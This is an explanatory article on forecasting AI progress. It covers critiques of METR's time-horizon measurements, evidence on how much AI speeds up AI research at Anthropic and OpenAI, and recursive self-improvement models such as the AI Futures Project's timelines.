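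People fail long tasks too, so a fixed success rate is an odd standard for human-level ability. In the 2025 study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. A forum post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls below people's. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the one in the title, is more than 800,000 years. That drops to 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's participants did. The horizon is useless as a measurement if it can change that much, but the estimated date at which AI would match people on these tasks moved only from early 2026 to late 2026.

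### How good the measurements are

Critics have complained since 2025 that the result depends on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for that year's models, so a model that solved one or two more would have a considerably longer horizon. A company could also train a model on similar problems to improve its result.

The new tasks in TH1.1 lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

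Across the whole suite, 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated how errors in the human times would affect the results. If the times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

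An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that does depend on task length. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

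GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed this easy stretch just as the trend seemed to accelerate. This may partly explain why the doubling times measured since 2023 and since 2024 are so short. METR's assumption holds fairly well outside the stretch, so growth from one hour to 16 hours is a better basis for forecasting. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

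### Whether test results carry over to real work

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark's design is too weak for its role as a guide to AI progress. METR largely agrees that its tasks differ from real work, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

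To measure the difference, Kwa and colleagues gave the longer tasks a messiness score from 0 to 16, with points for features such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the AI models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that relationship held beyond the data, their success rate on a task with a score of 9 would be about 47 percentage points lower than on an average-scoring task of the same length.

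But success rates had risen equally fast on the messier tasks and the cleaner ones, by about 40 percentage points on tasks under an hour. This is the best evidence that messiness makes progress come later but doesn't reduce its rate. The evidence is limited because even the messier half of the tasks was tidy compared with most research.

How long a task takes also depends on a person's experience with the project. When METR used problems from its own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents performed as METR's curves predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse when it was based on the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

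AI models have done poorly in more recent tests on real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) converted models' index scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with horizons based on what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the internal-use horizon for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model of September 1, 2026, which is 133 times the internal-use horizon for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply internal-use horizons of about 12 minutes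 for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from index scores, which may be a weakness. But the conversion would have to be very wrong to explain the result, because at 5 index points per doubling of the horizon, a 33-fold gap equals about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress. Anthropic may also be far ahead of both companies. That could help explain the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold one, which compares the same models on benchmarks and at work.

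The replies about the choice of tasks are stronger. METR checked that a person could complete every task in its original suite, while employees may give an AI work that nobody could finish as described. If 15% of the tasks at a company are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a β of 1, that reduces its 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, no AI can have an 80% horizon.

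The remaining gap would be about eightfold, which is within the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and its maintainers. If the companies' figures reflect how long a task would take their own experienced staff, these two effects together could explain the whole gap. This is only a possibility, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible. Even if it is correct, it would do little to reassure a company that wants AI to do the work its experienced staff do now.

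A constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates in the table by five doublings, or about 18 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. Slower growth would delay them more, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A fixed share of impossible tasks cannot explain this, because it shortens the horizon by the same factor each month. But as models improve, employees may give them harder problems that would take a person just as long, which would make the measured horizon grow more slowly than the models' ability. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether the tasks became harder in this way or whether AI is improving more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks.

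## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI can bring AGI closer without doing research on its own, if it helps people build the next models faster. Suppose AGI would take ten more years at the pace of 2024. If AI help makes progress 1.2 times as fast, AGI would take a little over eight years, and if it doubles the pace, AGI would take five. The time would be shorter still if AI helped more as the models improved.

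Published figures for how much AI speeds up AI research range from a slight slowdown to a 12-fold speedup, partly because they measure different things. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up writing code. *Labor uplift* is the factor by which it speeds up all of a researcher's work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. *Research acceleration* is the factor by which it speeds up AI progress as a whole. A large coding uplift can produce a modest labor uplift and an even smaller research acceleration.

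### From faster code to faster progress

Suppose researchers spend a fraction f of their time on coding, and AI makes them c times as fast at it. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − f) + f/c days, so the labor uplift L is:

L = 1 / (1 − f + f/c)

If coding takes up half of the working time and becomes ten times as fast, L is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, L would only be 2, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

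Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt combines the two inputs in a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

S = L^0.55 × X^0.45

S is how much faster algorithms and other software improve, and X is the compute available for experiments relative to its usual trend. Doubling both labor and X doubles S, but doubling labor alone multiplies S by only 1.46.

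Training compute also contributes to progress, but faster software research doesn't speed up the growth of training compute. If software normally accounts for a fraction s of progress, and software progress speeds up by a factor of S, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1 + s(S − 1). The table assumes that s is two thirds, that coding takes half of a researcher's time, and that experimental compute stays on trend.

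| Coding uplift | Labor uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |

The labor formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. When code takes less time to write, researchers can switch to projects that need more of it, and their labor uplift may then exceed 2.

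### Felt speed and measured speed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgment still matters because companies continue to rely on employees' impressions of how much AI helps.

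METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) used newer data and estimated speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some kept tasks out of the experiment for that reason. Trials like this get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because they need people to do some of the work without it.

Surveys avoid that difficulty but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. Someone who makes an elaborate chart in five minutes instead of two hours has worked 24 times as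 fast, but may have added little value.

METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the basis of other evidence.

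Counting code gives a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated the resulting labor uplift by assuming that research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and that AI helps only with the code. Output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The result stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can substitute for other research work.

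The calculation is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, for example, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave only about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

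In the formulas above, uplifts of 2.5 and 1.6 speed up overall progress by factors of about 1.4 and 1.2, respectively.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can measure how fast the models themselves improve, which avoids having to convert code into progress. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, putting in about as much time as two or three full-time employees would have. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

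METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of METR's team supported the conclusion, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

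| Analysis of index scores | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models made nearly as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the old rate. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. These assumptions stretch or squeeze the scale, and they produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fitted the data about equally well.

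Unreleased models strengthen the case that the speedup will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation much less convincing. However, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup.

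METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much was due to AI. One said AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

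AI was still mostly assisting people. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers had seen "signs of life". In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to report how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls estimate labor uplift, so the result doesn't conflict with a doubling of overall progress.

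Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can examine the index scores, which are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, but they have to trust METR about the 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

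METR disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April 2026, it described the effect of AI on its research as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress. In August, it reported publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that a private version of the August report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe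 from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, though it has not let an outside group examine its research pace in the same way. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the company's research organization. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Experiments per researcher were also at a record high, but available compute had grown too, so OpenAI could not attribute the increase to agents alone.

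The agents still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the heaviest users were spending $23,000 a day on agents.

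This unevenness limits the labor uplift in the same way that non-coding work does. If AI made three quarters of a researcher's work ten times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the uplift would be about 3. The rise from 23% to 46% may understate the models' progress if researchers delegated harder problems over time, or overstate it if they learned not to delegate problems that agents handle badly.

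OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. This is probably better than asking them to estimate the speed-up directly, because they can compare AI with resources whose value they already know.

### The dispute over the cause

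Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates the labor uplift that METR's result requires. If training compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the labor uplift has to be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

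Cotra then raises the estimate because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, the labor uplift may need to be a factor of about 10, close to the factor of 12 in Anthropic's staff polls.

The agreement between Cotra's figure and the polls is weaker evidence than it appears. Her figure depends on the assumption that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the polls rely on people's own estimates of their productivity, which developers in METR's 2025 trial got wrong. Karthik Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

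Greenblatt had expected a much smaller effect. After Anthropic suggested in spring 2026 that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the labor uplift was 1.55. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast that overall progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The two figures are consistent, since an uplift of 1.55 produces an acceleration of about 1.2 in the formulas above. With the same exponents, doubling the pace of progress requires a labor uplift of roughly 5 to 7, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. If METR's estimate and Greenblatt's model are both right, either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months or something else sped up progress.

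Tadepalli proposes experimental compute as an explanation for the acceleration. He at first largely accepted METR's findings and showed that a sevenfold labor uplift could explain a roughly 1.6-fold acceleration. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), published about two weeks after METR's assessment, argues that this uplift is implausible and that METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more compute for experiments because they can use it better.

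In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI help does not increase. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, the extra compute also means that doubling the pace of progress requires a labor uplift of 3 instead of about 5. Tadepalli's later analysis puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% once it includes this extra compute.

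Tadepalli does not have Anthropic's figures and infers the increase in experimental compute from the company's incentives. METR may have seen the relevant data, but the redactions make it impossible to tell how it accounted for them. How to divide the credit between AI and compute also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the extra progress. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because money and chip supply limit how long a company can raise compute above its trend, while better models could keep raising the labor uplift.

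Tadepalli finds the sevenfold uplift implausible because of what researchers should be willing to give up to keep it. With Greenblatt's exponents, making labor seven times as fast is worth as much as having 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, times the experimental compute. A company with that uplift should therefore be willing to lose 91% of its experimental compute rather than its AI models. Extra people help less than extra speed, because they have to coordinate and can't all work on the same step. If the value of a team grows with the square root of its size, a sevenfold speed-up equals a team 49 times as large, and the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models.

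Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. Cotra seems comfortable with something close to the second, writing that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Cotra pictures a tenfold uplift as researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, not as each researcher having ten assistants.

OpenAI's survey suggests a much smaller speedup. Losing 40% of headcount divides the team's size by 1.67, and the square root of that is 1.29. Losing 30% of compute has the same effect as dividing labor speed by 1.34. Both answers imply a labor uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

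The 1.3 figure probably understates the full effect of AI, because OpenAI's question asked for a comparison with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2. But METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, when researchers also had AI help, so the uplift gained since then is more relevant. The survey has other weaknesses as evidence about Anthropic. It covers a different company, its answers are still judgments, and the median doesn't show how much the heaviest users gain. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

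Together, the two skeptical estimates, a labor uplift of 1.3 and twice the usual experimental compute, would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below its estimate of 2 for Anthropic. To reach 2 with the same labor uplift, Anthropic would need more than five times its usual experimental compute. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore much stronger if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

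Google DeepMind's recent progress also supports Tadepalli's side. Its newest models have nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though its research-automation results look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI help now determined how fast a company progresses, Anthropic's lead should be growing. This evidence is weak because, as Tadepalli acknowledges, Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead than its public ones.

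The cause of the speedup also affects what forecasters can infer from it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of experimental compute getting in the way, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views about compute bottlenecks. Davidson adds that compute could still hold back progress later. But if Anthropic greatly increased its experimental compute over the same period, the past year doesn't show what extra labor can achieve without extra compute.

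## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results should speed it up further. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process *recursive self-improvement*, and the earliest AGI forecasts come from models that include it.

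### When the loop accelerates

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the simplest equation for the loop:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly the speed of progress depends on the capability already reached. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

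| r | Length of the next three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17, 24 and 34 months | Growth continues, but more slowly than an exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | A passes every finite level within 41 months |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Growth would reach some limit first, but it could follow the third pattern for a long way before then.

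The value of r comes from two opposing effects, which economists describe with a formula for the growth of knowledge:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. A positive β means each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential.

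The result can change once AI does the research. If A is how efficiently AI software uses compute, a company with a fixed amount of compute, C, has C × A units of AI labor. Replacing L with C × A gives r = 1 + λ − β. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the labor gained from each improvement then outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one. If λ is 0.7, for example, a β of 0.4 gives an r of 1.3, and a β of 1 gives an r of 0.7. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the same question as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

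Ord notes that the equation leaves out the time each trip around the loop takes. A company has to train the improved model before that model can do any research. If this time has a fixed minimum, capability can grow faster than any exponential but can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. The third row of the table is possible only if the time per trip keeps shrinking toward zero.

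Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Crox later updated, brought this loop into AGI forecasting. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them than to automate a fifth. In the model, automating tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, a summary by a more skeptical reader, Davidson's median estimate was that it would take 2.9 years (80% interval 0.8 to 12.5) to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

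### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project described its current model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In each simulation, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. These abilities, together with an AI company's human staff and compute for experiments, determine how much research gets done. Research makes software more efficient, though less so as ideas become harder to find. The gain in efficiency raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats. Running the model many times with different inputs produces a probability distribution over dates.

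**Coding.** The model takes as an input the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. This is an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers and do as much coding as they would without AI, using 5% of the company's compute. Before then, AI speeds up research by writing code for people's experiments.

**Research taste.** Once coding is automated, making it even faster adds little, because compute limits how many experiments the company can run. It can still get more from each experiment by choosing better ones. In the August 2026 version, Lifland and Kokotajlo both assume that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, at a rate the group estimated from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. AI first replaces the researchers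 with the worst taste, which changes little, and then gradually replaces the rest. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when AI's taste matches that of the best human.

**From SAR to general ability.** AI then improves itself without human researchers until it reaches TED-AI and eventually superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. In some simulations this takes months. In others the acceleration dies down, and further progress requires more compute.

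Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to isolate the effect of better software. The AI Futures Project ran a similar test on its model in December 2025. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, equivalent to an r of about 0.74 in Ord's equation. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shortened at least as fast as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, much like the bottom row of the table. Taste alone therefore did not produce a runaway in the median case, but the full model's takeoffs were faster than this test implies because compute also grew and coding improved.

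In August 2026, the group began simulating the training run of the leading model, because a company can't use a software improvement until it has trained a model with it. This change added the delay that Ord emphasizes and made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To get a date from the model, someone must first choose how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The AI Futures Project originally chose this amount by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but now says the method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether the right 80% horizon was one month or 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling.

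The August 2026 update added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and relies on a guess of how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Linking revenue to capability instead of time lets the forecast account for slower compute growth. But revenue also depends on other factors, such as profit margins and how much compute a company devotes to customers.

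The group gives the most weight to the other new method, which extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the method assumes that uplift *minus one* grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

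Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |

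The required uplift is the hardest input to measure, but it has the smallest effect here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity to the required uplift is the method's main advantage over using time horizons.

The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it is weak. That evidence comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus one, grew 12-fold, so it doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But the two survey figures can't establish a trend, because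 the first is the median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

The full model also allows the doubling time to shorten as AI automates more of the work. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs without calculating what they implied, and became somewhat more confident when the dates agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods rely on the same compute projections and one person's guesses. The group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for it.

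### How the group's forecasts have moved

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | 2030 (Automated Coder) | mid-2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) |
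| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

The superhuman coder of 2025 was slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

In December 2025, the group's forecasts moved later, mainly because it had improved its model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of that difference came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had not properly accounted for ideas becoming harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up. Updating the inputs, projecting slower growth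 in compute and staff, and including experimental compute each added about another year.

Reports that the group expects 2034 are based on this revision, which later updates have replaced. In the December post, Kokotajlo's version of the model gives 2034 as the date for an Automated Coder if time horizons grow only exponentially. Kokotajlo thought faster growth was more likely and gave 2030 as the median.

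In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates one to two years earlier, after METR released its new task set and the latest models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also revised his judgment of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder, lowering it from three years to one.

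The forecasts moved slightly earlier in August 2026, though the new uplift and revenue methods made little difference to the dates. Kokotajlo moved the model's result one month earlier because AI had been progressing at about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland moved it later, for the same reasons as in December. Brendan Halstead, who was new to the forecast, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The three still disagreed a good deal. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's 90th percentile as April 2030 and Lifland's as October 2070.

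On November 10, 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now expected SAR in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. The group interpreted it as saying that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) The group then estimated SAR's arrival in several ways:

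| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software gains alone cause a runaway | Sometime in 2027 |
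| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation of taste assumes that progress stays at its new pace, so unlike the filtered model, it doesn't depend on the feedback loop continuing to strengthen. The filtered model gives an earlier date partly because, in most of the simulations that match METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the simulations that passed.

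### Criticisms and replies

In August, even the model's distribution based on Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and have begun looking for the reason, but they have no firm conclusions yet.

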